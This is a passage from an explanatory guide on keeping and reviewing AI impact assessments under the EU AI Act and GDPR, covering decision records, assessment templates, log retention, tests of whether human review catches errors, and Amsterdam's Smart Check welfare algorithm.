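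| FRIA: human oversight | Monthly spot checks | Review of every refusal in the new group |
| FRIA: response to harm | Complaints form | Fast appeals, and reopened refusals from January onwards |
| DPIA: personal data | Payslips | Tax returns and invoices, which may name the applicant's clients |
| DPIA: accuracy | Regular monthly income | Irregular income that the system may misinterpret |
| DPIA: risks to people | Loss of a personal loan | Loss of a loan that someone needs to earn a living |
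| DPIA: necessity and proportionality | Comparison for the original group | Comparison with assessment by hand for the self-employed |
| DPIA: views of the people concerned | Views of salaried customers | Views of refused self-employed applicants |
| DPIA: automated decisions | The system refuses applicants by itself | An officer confirms or reverses each refusal in the new group |

The bank is still processing the data to assess whether people can repay, so the entry on purpose can stay the same. The bank may need to review the storage period, because tax returns and invoices contain more information than payslips and it may have no reason to keep them for as long.

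The bank will have to enter the results in the European Commission's final template, whichever method it uses for the analysis. If the form has only one box for the error rate, the bank should still enter the rate for each group. After a change of this size, it should also send the revised form to the market surveillance authority as a precaution.

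## Recording the decisions and the reasons for them

Once the bank has decided what to do about its self-employed applicants, it has to write the decision down so that someone who wasn't there can understand it later. The revised fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) isn't enough, because none of its six elements covers the decision to accept the risk. The bank also needs a decision record, a dated entry that states what it decided, the evidence it relied on, and what would make it reconsider.

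### A complete entry and an empty one

The table shows an invented entry for the trial with 1,000 self-employed applicants, next to one with only the words "risk reviewed, acceptable". During the trial, officers decide all other self-employed applications by hand.

| Field | Complete entry | Weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May the bank use the scoring system for self-employed applicants, given that it wrongly refuses about 6% of them? | – |
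| System version | Version 4.2, in use since January 2028 | – |
| Evidence and its date | Sample of 500 applications, April 2028: 30 wrongful refusals, so the true rate is probably 4–8%. Study of officers' decisions, 2026: 4%. Interviews with ten refused applicants, May 2028. The provider has not disclosed how many self-employed people were in the training data. | – |
| Options rejected | Permanent assessment by hand: safest, but applicants would wait longer. Use for all 10,000 applicants with manual review: could harm hundreds if the review fails. | – |
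| Advice, and reasons for departing from it | The data protection officer advised waiting for a retrained version. The committee went ahead because the provider gave no date and the trial has a strict limit. | – |
| Dissent | The head of complaints voted against, expecting busy officers to confirm the system's refusals without checking them. | – |
| Residual risk accepted | Up to 40 wrongful refusals among 1,000 applicants, with 30 as the best estimate | "Risk reviewed, acceptable" |
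| Who accepted it, and with what authority | Credit risk committee, 10 July 2028, under the bank's risk policy. The manager who proposed the extension did not vote. | – |
| Conditions | An officer reviews every refusal within two working days. Officers reopen all refusals since January by 30 September. | – |
| What reopens the decision | A second officer rechecks each refusal that the first one confirms. The trial stops at the 41st wrongful refusal, or if the system version changes. | – |
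| Next review | 15 January 2029. Permission ends on 31 January unless the committee renews it. | – |

Suppose a new employee reviews the trial in January 2029 and finds 35 wrongful refusals. She can see from the complete entry that this is worse than the bank expected but within the limit it accepted. If she had only the weak entry, she couldn't tell whether 35 was a good result, or even whether anyone had considered self-employed applicants separately, and she would have to start the assessment again.

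### How a later reviewer uses the fields

The committee's question was about self-employed people, so a manager can't later cite the entry as permission to score small companies. The decision also covers only the recorded version of the system. If the provider installs version 4.3 in October, the sample of 500 will describe a system the bank no longer uses.

The record should include the date of each piece of evidence. The study of officers was two years old when the committee relied on it, and officers who have assessed few applications by hand since January may have become less accurate.

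The entry should also list questions that nobody could answer, so that the next reviewer knows to ask them again. A question may go unanswered, for example, because the provider depends on another company for the information, as Punzi and colleagues describe.

The reasons for rejecting an option show when to reconsider it. The committee decided not to wait for a retrained version because the provider gave no date. If that version arrives in November, this reason no longer applies, and the bank should reconsider the option.

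Advice and dissent need separate fields because an adviser makes a recommendation, while a dissenter takes part in the decision and disagrees with it. Each entry should give the person's reasons as well as their position. The bank can test the head of complaints' prediction. It was right if officers confirm nearly every refusal and the second officer finds many mistakes among them.

The entry should give the residual risk as a number of people in a named group. It must also cite the rule that allows the person or committee to accept the risk. If a project manager signs for a risk that only the committee may accept, the bank hasn't accepted it.

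A condition is something the bank must do, while the reopening threshold is a result that requires the bank to decide again. The entry for the threshold must include the measure, the number and the method of counting. With a limit of 40, the trial would stop after about 680 applications even if officers corrected none of the system's mistakes.

### Decisions not to update

An organisation should also record its decisions to leave an assessment unchanged. These are easy to lose, because no document changes. Suppose the share of the city's job applicants who are over fifty rises from 10 to 14 per cent. The equality officer checks the error rate for this group and finds that it hasn't changed. Her entry could be short:

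> 3 May 2028: The share of applicants over fifty has risen from 10% to 14%. In a sample of 1,000 rejections in this group, 4% were mistakes, the same rate as in the FRIA. The conclusion on age still holds, so we are not updating the FRIA. We will check again when the share reaches 18% or in December, whichever comes first. (Equality officer)

The entry shows that the city looked at the change and gives the next reviewer a starting point. If the share reaches 18 per cent, she can see that it has risen by eight points since the FRIA, although each step was only four points. For a trivial change, such as a corrected spelling mistake, one line with a date is enough.

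### Three templates compared

The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) covers much of what a decision record needs. It has one version history for the processing and another for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A controller that revises a DPIA can tick a box for a change in the risks and specify whether the processing or its organisational or social context has changed. The form also has fields for the scope, the alternatives considered, the residual risk, and the data protection officer's advice and how the controller implemented it. If the controller didn't consult the people concerned, it has to explain why.

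The last page of the form offers four decisions: abandon the processing, consult the authority, approve the processing, or approve it with conditions. The controller may "optionally" justify its choice, so a form can be complete without reasons for the decision. The form has no field for a threshold for reopening the assessment or for the next review date. The EDPB explains that controllers should document their decision-making and review methods outside the form.

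The fields for approval and conditional approval are less useful than they look. A responsible official approves the DPIA as complete, which is different from accepting the risk. Conditional approval lets processing start only after the controller has met the conditions, so it suits a condition such as training the officers first, but not a rule to stop at the 41st wrongful refusal. The bank could put that rule in the field for monitoring plans and link to its decision record there.

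The template was open for consultation until June 2026, and the final version doesn't appear to have come out by early December. The EDPB expects national authorities to adopt it as their only template or to make their own compatible with it. Its use is voluntary, but *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, a note by the law firm Matheson, points out that a pending EU proposal could make a common template mandatory.

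The 64-page joint template from DPD en xarxa, the Catalan network, begins with a single project description for both the DPIA and the FRIA, so the two are less likely to describe different versions of the system. But its index lists no heading for the decision, the approval or a version history. It is also designed mainly for new projects. Users mark the system's current phase, and the last option is deployment, so a system in its third year of use gets the same mark as a newly deployed one.

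The third document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is the final draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025. It is a guide to the whole process, which an organisation can follow without seeking certification. It advises organisations to assign responsibility for approval and escalation, and to define how often they update an assessment and which changes call for a new one. They should reassess before making such a change. The bank extended the system in January but did not examine the effects until April, and dated entries show that order.

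According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary of the published standard by the law firm CMS, the approval procedure should specify who signs and when the organisation needs outside validation. The example form in the standard's final draft has headings for the system, its data, the people affected, and its benefits and harms, but none for the decision.

The EDPB template is the best starting point of the three, because it at least requires a decision. With any of them, the organisation itself has to add the reasons, the threshold and the next review date.

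### Keeping old versions

An organisation should save each approved version of an assessment as a separate document and leave that version unedited. Suppose the system refuses a plumber in February 2028 and she complains a year later. If the bank overwrote its FRIA in July, the only version left describes officers who review every refusal. The bank might then tell her that an officer had checked her case, although nobody did in February.

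Each version needs a number, its start and end dates, a short list of changes, and a link to the decision that approved it. If someone finds a mistake in an old version, they should correct it in a new one and explain the correction. The bank should also keep a one-page index so that staff know which version is current.

References to the DPIA in the FRIA should include the version number, for example "DPIA version 5, section on accuracy", so that later changes to the DPIA do not alter the approved FRIA. The bank still has to decide whether those changes require a new version of the FRIA.

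### Linking decisions to system logs

A reviewer may need to check the figures in a decision record against the system's logs. Article 12 of the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Article lists what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the result, so a bank should check that its credit-scoring logs include the system version, the time, the score and any change made by an officer. The instructions for use must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

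The entry should describe the log data precisely enough for someone else to repeat the count, for example "all self-employed applicants scored by version 4.2 between 10 January and 31 March 2028". The bank should also save a copy of the data it used, with codes in place of names, because the original logs may be deleted while the decision is still in effect.

### How long to keep the documents

The AI Act sets long retention periods for some of the provider's documents and short ones for logs, but none for the deployer's FRIA.

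| Documents | Who keeps them | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, quality management documents, EU declaration of conformity, and any decisions by outside certification bodies | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Automatic logs under the provider's control | Provider | Six months |
| Automatic logs under the deployer's control | Deployer | Six months |
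| FRIA and decision records | Deployer | None stated in Article 27 |
| DPIA | Controller | None stated in Article 35 of the GDPR |

The retention period for logs must also suit the system's intended purpose, but other laws, especially data protection law, can set a different period. Banks follow the record-keeping rules in financial services law.

The ten years appear to run from the date the system first goes on the market, not from its latest update. If a provider starts selling a tool in 2028 and installs a minor update in 2037, it might discard the documentation in 2038. A deployer should therefore keep its own copies of the instructions for use and the test results it relied on.

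An organisation can sensibly keep a FRIA and its decision records for as long as the system is in use, and afterwards until the time limit under national law for claims about the system's decisions has passed. Most of these records contain counts and reasons, so the organisation can usually keep them without applicants' names.

### What public bodies must register or publish

From December 2027, public authorities must register their use of Annex III systems in an EU database before they begin. The July 2026 amendment kept this duty. A city using a hiring tool has to provide:

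- its contact details and those of the person who submits the information;
- a link to the provider's entry for the tool;
- a summary of the FRIA's findings;
- a summary of the DPIA, where one applies.

The city must keep this information up to date. If the provider hasn't registered the tool, the city may not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. The bank doesn't have to register, because the duty covers private organisations only when they act on behalf of a public body.

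Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Deployers don't submit either summary there, so the public has the least information about some of the uses that can cause the greatest harm. Deployers register critical infrastructure systems at national level.

The Act requires a current summary but not the date of the last change, earlier versions or the reasons for accepting the risk. If the city replaced the old summary after losing a recruiter, readers would see the new number of wrongful rejections without learning that it had nearly tripled. The city could solve this by adding a version number, a date and a sentence about what changed. Canada goes further by requiring federal departments to publish the final results of their assessments.

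The GDPR doesn't require anyone to publish a DPIA. The Article 29 Working Party suggests that publishing a summary could foster trust, and notes that the data protection authority must receive the full document during a consultation or on request. The EDPB warns against publishing sensitive information, for example about security.

### Whether candid records create legal risks

The bank's lawyer might dislike the complete entry because it contains an estimate that the bank will wrongly refuse about 30 people, advice that the committee didn't follow, and a vote against the decision. If one of the people refused sues, her lawyer will want to see it. An adviser who thinks only about that lawsuit might well prefer an entry that says only "risk reviewed, acceptable". Staff who see a colleague's frank entry used against the bank may also write less next time, which would make later reviews worse.

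One solution is to write a separate public summary, so that staff can describe problems openly in the internal record without worrying that a competitor or journalist will read it. The summary should leave out security details and trade secrets but keep the error rate for each group, because without those rates readers would miss the main problem. This is only a partial solution, because the data protection authority can still ask for the full DPIA, and a court may be able to order the bank to disclose other records.

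A duty to give reasons addresses the incentive more directly, because it makes an empty entry risky too. Under the GDPR, controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply. The Article 29 Working Party notes that authorities can fine a controller for doing a DPIA incorrectly as well as for not doing one. "Risk reviewed, acceptable" would be a poor defence. But the duty has to cover the decision itself. As long as the EDPB template makes the justification optional, a cautious lawyer has a good reason to leave it blank. A simple improvement would be to make that field compulsory whenever a controller approves processing despite a serious remaining risk.

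An empty entry also doesn't remove the other evidence. The bank would still have the sample with 30 wrongful refusals in its files, and probably e-mails about it. It would lack only the document showing that it compared the alternatives, limited the trial and decided when to stop. A candid record helps an organisation that made a defensible decision, and the harm it does to one that knowingly accepted an indefensible risk is not a good reason to avoid keeping it.

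Careful wording can reduce the remaining legal risk. The entry should record facts that the next reviewer needs, such as "Officers found 30 wrongful refusals in a sample of 500", and leave out legal conclusions that a credit officer may not be qualified to draw, such as "The system breaks equality law". The bank can keep its lawyers' advice in a separate file, since the confidentiality rules for legal advice differ between countries. The field for dissent is probably the hardest to protect, because colleagues can put pressure on a dissenter before anyone writes anything down. The head of complaints should therefore write that part of the entry herself, and nobody else should be able to edit it.

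## Checking that the mitigations work in use

The bank approved its trial on the assumption that officers would correct many of the system's wrongful refusals. Most impact assessments make similar assumptions, which an organisation can test properly only once the system handles real cases.

### From seven requirements to binding rules

In April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the European Commission, published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, an early European list of things to check. Its *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) turned them into a checklist for developers and deployers, after a pilot with more than 350 participants. On the checklist's website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group describes it as a basis for self-evaluation, so nobody outside the organisation has to check the answers.

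For hiring, credit and benefits tools, the AI Act's binding requirements in Articles 9 to 15 will apply from December 2027. They don't include the group's requirement on societal and environmental well-being, which the Act leaves mainly to voluntary codes. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a chapter from a training course on data protection, notes that Articles 10 to 15 define only the essential elements and leave providers to devise their own measures. ALTAI is still a useful list of topics, but completing it doesn't prove that a system complies with the Act.

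### Claims that can fail

The bank can tick off human oversight on a checklist as soon as it has named a reviewer. A testable claim also needs a measure, a threshold, a sample, an owner and an action to take if the claim fails. The table lists such a claim for the bank under each of the seven requirements, with invented thresholds.

| Requirement | Mitigation promised | Measure and threshold | Sample | Owner | Action on failure |
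|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Officers review refusals of self-employed applicants | Officers correct at least 50% of wrongful refusals | Random refusals | Head of lending | Return these applications to officers |
| Technical robustness and safety | Harmless differences in a file don't change the result | At most 1 in 100 results changes | 200 pairs of test files after each update | IT manager | Restore the previous version |
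| Privacy and data governance | The bank removes clients' names from invoices | No names remain after 30 days | 100 random files a quarter | Data manager | Delete the names and repair the process |
| Transparency | Refusal letters explain the decision | 80% of readers can give the main reason | 50 refused applicants a quarter | Customer service manager | Rewrite the letter and test it again |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system treats women and men equally well | Wrongful refusal rates differ by at most one percentage point | Random applications from each group | Credit model manager | Stop using the version that fails |
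| Societal and environmental well-being | Wrongful refusals don't push people towards expensive lenders | At most 10% of those wrongly refused borrow at a higher rate | Calls to people whom the bank wrongly refused | Product manager | Refund the extra interest |
| Accountability | Applicants get a quick answer to appeals | 90% receive a decision within five working days | All appeals | Head of complaints | Add staff |

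The owner is the person who must act when the claim fails. Someone else should do the measuring.

### In place, in use and effective

A reviewer should ask separately whether a mitigation is in place, whether people use it, and whether it reduces harm, because each question needs different evidence.

| Mitigation | In place | In use | Reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | The software holds each refusal until an officer decides | Officers open the applicant's documents | Officers correct wrongful refusals |
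| Fairness correction | The provider has built a corrected version | That version scores live applications | Fewer wrongful refusals in the affected group, and no more in others |
| Accuracy alarm | The alarm has a set threshold | Someone investigates each alarm | The error rate falls afterwards |
| Notice | The letter mentions the software | Applicants read and understand it | More wrongly refused people challenge the decision |
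| Complaint route | A test complaint arrives | Wrongly refused people complain | The bank corrects mistakes in time to help |

The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), from the data protection authority for EU institutions, covers more than the second question, which an organisation can easily answer from logs. After implementing a measure, the organisation also assesses whether it has reduced the risk enough, and adds others if it hasn't.

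### Whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes

*Better together* explains that under Article 14 of the AI Act, human overseers should be able to understand and respond to anomalies, potentially including unfair results. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A deployer therefore shouldn't assume that the provider has dealt with the problem.

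The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

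About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both models equally often. Those who decided without a model favoured women, those who used the fair model favoured neither sex, and those who used the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The models changed who succeeded even though their influence was modest. When a model graded one applicant two points higher, the professionals still chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time.

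The task was artificial, but the participants do similar work for a living. In later interviews, some said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone isn't enough and recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes.

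Medical studies differ on how well clinicians catch an AI system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, however, cardiologists identified most of a language model's invented statements, and made fewer errors with the model than without it.

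Reviewers may do better when they can check the evidence quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check whether debt claims met the legal requirements. Some of the students, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that linked its recommendations to passages in the case files. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and worked 26 per cent faster than the students without it. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

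The students had ten minutes per case, while court staff in Los Angeles have about four. The researchers audited 188 claims that the court had granted and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have led to rejection. A deployer that gives reviewers four minutes per file should expect them to miss defects too, although the court staff were not checking AI output.

Field studies don't settle whether human oversight works. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models' scores to show university admissions officers for each of 19,545 applications. The models put more than 70 per cent of applicants in different score bands, but a higher score didn't meaningfully raise the chance of admission. This suggests the officers decided independently of the score, although the study couldn't show whether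 their decisions were right. The paper also summarises a study in which child welfare screening staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, and another in which Kentucky judges' overrides in bail decisions increased racial disparities.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that most overrides by lenders are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. The results differ so much that a bank has to measure its own correction rate instead of using one from another study.

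### Sampling the bank's reviews

Suppose the system wrongly refused 60 people in the bank's trial and officers corrected 25 of these refusals, leaving 35, within the limit of 40. The correction rate was 42 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 54 per cent, which includes the assumed 50 per cent. In January 2029 the committee extends the system to all 10,000 self-employed applicants a year. It keeps the officers' review but drops the second officer's recheck, which would take too long for so many cases.

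The system refuses about 3,000 of these applicants a year. The bank knows how many refusals its officers reverse, but when an officer confirms a refusal, nobody looks at it again. The bank therefore doesn't know how many mistakes the officers miss. To find out, it can take these steps:

1. List every refusal by the system, including those that officers later reverse.
2. Choose refusals at random before the officers review them, without telling the officers which ones.
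3. Have experienced lenders from another team judge the chosen files without seeing the score or the officer's decision, as in the city's sample of rejections.
4. Count the wrongful refusals, and how many of them the officers had corrected.

Reviewing only appeals would be easier, but people who appeal may differ from those who give up. Some organisations, though, couldn't list the people their system excluded. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, found that Barcelona's public job service had no record of which candidates its search software left out.

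Over the first year, the bank's examiners check 1,000 refusals and judge 200 of them wrongful. The officers had corrected 50 of the 200, or 25 per cent. The usual formula for a 95 per cent interval gives the range of true rates that fit this result, allowing for chance:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share corrected and n is the number of wrongful refusals in the sample:

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200) = 0.25 ± 0.06

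The true rate is probably between 19 and 31 per cent, below the assumed 50 per cent. So of the 600 self-employed people whom the system wrongly refuses each year, about 450 don't get a loan, rather than 300. With the 800 in the original group, the total is about 1,250, rather than 1,100. The committee accepted the risk based on a figure that is now wrong, so the bank must reopen the assessment.

The comparison with officers working without the system is less certain. Those officers wrongly refused about 400 self-employed people a year. The sample contained 150 missed mistakes in 1,000 refusals, which corresponds to about 380 to 520 a year. The system with manual review is probably worse than officers alone, but the sample doesn't prove it. Since the bank has to justify using the system, it should return these applications to its officers until it has a better form of review.

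The bank waited too long to check. If it had re-examined all 250 refusals in the first month, it would have found about 50 wrongful refusals. With that many cases, a correction rate near 25 per cent would have had an interval of roughly 15 to 40 per cent, which excludes 50 per cent.

The bank should also reopen the 150 cases in which its examiners found mistakes. This helps those applicants, but the bank can't count it as a success of the officers' review.

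If the bank samples some groups more heavily than others, it must weight the results. Suppose it examined all 200 refusals of farmers and a quarter of the other 2,800, and found 90 missed mistakes in each set of files. Each mistake in the second set represents four, so the estimated yearly total would be 90 + 4 × 90 = 450. Without weights, the bank would apply the rate of 180 mistakes in 900 files to all 3,000 refusals and wrongly estimate 600 a year.

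All of these figures depend on the examiners' judgement. The bank could check that judgement by lending to a few refused applicants chosen at random and seeing whether they repay, but this might leave some of them with debts they can't afford.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam developed Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. An investigator can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, so wrongly flagging applicants can harm them even if they later receive the benefit. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more faulty applications and avoid bias.

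The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender or nationality. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city described the tool in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, which is a public list of Dutch government algorithms. There, the city promised that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. It also promised close monitoring and training against automation bias.

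Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model under four measures of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
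| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures, the model appeared biased against non-Dutch applicants, but on the last it was less reliable for Dutch applicants. When groups differ in how often an investigation is justified, an imperfect model generally can't perform equally for each group on all four. The city chose the share of all applicants wrongly flagged as its measure, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

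It then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

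The city corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Cases that justified an investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. For cases that didn't justify an investigation, the city did the reverse. In a new test, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

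In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation.

Some of the reversal may be due to chance. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 800 men and 12.2 per cent of 800 women, so that its error rate was 22 per cent higher for women. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. But the city had to show that the tool was fair enough to use, and its project manager conceded that it couldn't definitely rule out discrimination.

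The team wanted about one more year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too.

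The city's decision to stop was reasonable, because the tool had failed on both fairness and effectiveness. The city could have defended the decision more easily if it had also explained how it would reduce the caseworkers' bias. Accounts differ on whether the city kept a comparison group. The Pulitzer Center describes a human review of the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the manual process, so the city could no longer compare the two. A deployer that tests a fairness correction should keep the old process running on a random share of cases.

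The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the tool as out of use. It still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases, although the pilot contradicted both claims.

### Accuracy and robustness

In internal tests, Smart Check was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, but this advantage disappeared on live cases. One likely reason is that more than half of the training cases justified an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

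The share of a tool's flags that are correct depends on how common faulty applications are. In an invented example, a tool flags 80 per cent of faulty applications and wrongly flags 20 per cent of sound ones. In a test with 500 faulty applications out of 1,000, it makes 400 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so 80 per cent of its flags are correct. If only 70 out of 1,000 are faulty, it makes 56 correct flags and 186 wrong ones, so only 23 per cent are correct. A deployer should therefore measure accuracy on a random sample of its own cases.

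An accuracy threshold should also limit the number of people harmed. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* notes that an error rate tolerable for a thousand results a day may be unacceptable for a million.

Robustness needs different tests, which check whether irrelevant differences change the result. The bank could submit the same fictional application twice, once with a clear income statement and once with a slightly crooked scan of it. If the system refuses only the application with the crooked scan, the bank can see the fault without knowing whether the applicant would repay. The bank can use drift statistics to help decide when to repeat these tests between updates.

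### Notices and complaints

The bank can check that its refusal letters mention the software by reading a few of them, but it has to question applicants to find out whether they understand the letters. Suppose that 45 of 50 refused applicants remember the letter, but only 20 can say how to challenge the decision.

The useful measure of the complaint route is the share of wrongly rejected people who complain. To estimate it, the city needs to review a random sample of decisions, because the number of complaints alone doesn't show how many people were wrongly rejected. If the sample includes 50 wrongly rejected job applicants and only three of them complained, complaints can correct at most 6 per cent of these mistakes. The city should then ask the other 47 why they didn't complain. Some may not have known that software was involved, which a better notice could fix. Others may have found another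 job before the city would have replied, in which case only faster decisions on complaints would help.

The city could send the new notice to a random half of its rejected applicants. If more of the wrongly rejected people in that half get their decisions corrected than in the other half, the new notice works. A higher number of complaints isn't enough to show that it works, because the extra complaints may come from people whom the city rejected correctly.

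### When mitigations conflict

Mitigations can compete for the same staff time. Suppose the bank's officers have 1,500 hours a year to review 3,000 refusals, 600 of which are mistakes, and they correct 150 mistakes by spending half an hour on each refusal. If they instead spend an hour on each of 1,500 refusals picked at random, and correct 60 per cent of the 300 mistakes among them, they correct 180. At the same rate, they would correct 270 if the bank could choose 1,500 refusals that contained 450 of the mistakes, for example by starting with applicants who have irregular incomes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, also makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

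The disadvantage is that half of the refused applicants would get no human review, and the GDPR restricts important decisions that software makes alone. The bank would need a legal basis for these automated refusals and an easy way for those applicants to request a review.

Fairness can conflict with accuracy. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, removing gender and nationality lowered the lending model's accuracy from 91.7 to 84.5 per cent. Fairness checks can also conflict with privacy, since the bank can't compare error rates by nationality if it deletes that information. The bank could instead keep the information in a separate file that only the examiners can use. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations. Their own assistant therefore gives reviewers evidence they can check.

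Whenever the bank strengthens one mitigation, it should measure the others again. If any have become less effective, whoever accepted the residual risk should decide which loss to accept.

### Who should do the checking

Neither the officers who review refusals nor the manager who promised that the review would work should measure its success. The provider can supply tests but has a commercial interest in good results. In the bank, internal audit could draw the sample and lenders from another team could examine the files. Two small organisations could check each other's samples, provided they protect the applicants' data.

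*Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It notes that a public body may both provide and deploy a system, so a city that builds its own tool may need someone from outside to test it.

People in different roles also notice different problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that evaluates job interviews and may misjudge people whose first language isn't English. The oversight plan for this software covers individual results, performance across groups and discrimination. A recruiter who reads one application at a time can spot a strange result but will struggle to see a pattern across groups, so an analyst needs to look at the totals.

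Outsiders may think of groups that the organisation has overlooked. Amsterdam had not tested whether its model treated parents differently, but the journalists did. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust these figures, although the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An outside examiner with supervised access to the records would not have to rely as much on the city's figures.

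The people affected can object to a system itself as well as to its errors. Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to remove age and other variables from the model. In March 2022 it also asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. A bias test can't show whether screening is proportionate, so the checker should report that objection, along with the measurements, directly to whoever can stop the system.

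## What audits, court cases and studies show about reviews

Outsiders rarely get to read an impact assessment, and even more rarely get to compare several versions of it. The best evidence comes from interviews with providers and deployers, a British inquiry into one company's chatbot, court cases about facial recognition, and public audits in the Netherlands and New York. The British cases fall outside the AI Act, but the UK rules on data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) applied in the chatbot inquiry are worded almost identically to the GDPR's.

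### What providers and deployers say they do

For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 26 people who worked for providers or deployers and 12 experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. They discussed systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

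None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also looked at bias. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody working with public benefits mentioned the right to social security. Such gaps can last for years because a reviewer who starts from the old assessment tends to look for changes in the harms it already lists.

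Some organisations reviewed their systems informally. One provider in employment held quarterly meetings to discuss the assumptions behind its test data. Without records, an outsider can't tell what the meetings covered or whether anything changed afterwards. A deployer in employment measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new processes, measures or policies. In asylum, a deployer that passed reports to the security authorities never heard back, so it could not learn whether those reports were right.

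In one case, a deployer in education realised that a reading test might underrate children who speak another language at home. It asked the provider to adjust the texts and to let teachers register second-language learners.

Respondents named many mitigations, from staff training to outside audits, but in most cases FRA couldn't establish why the organisation had chosen a measure, how well it worked, or whether anyone had tested it.

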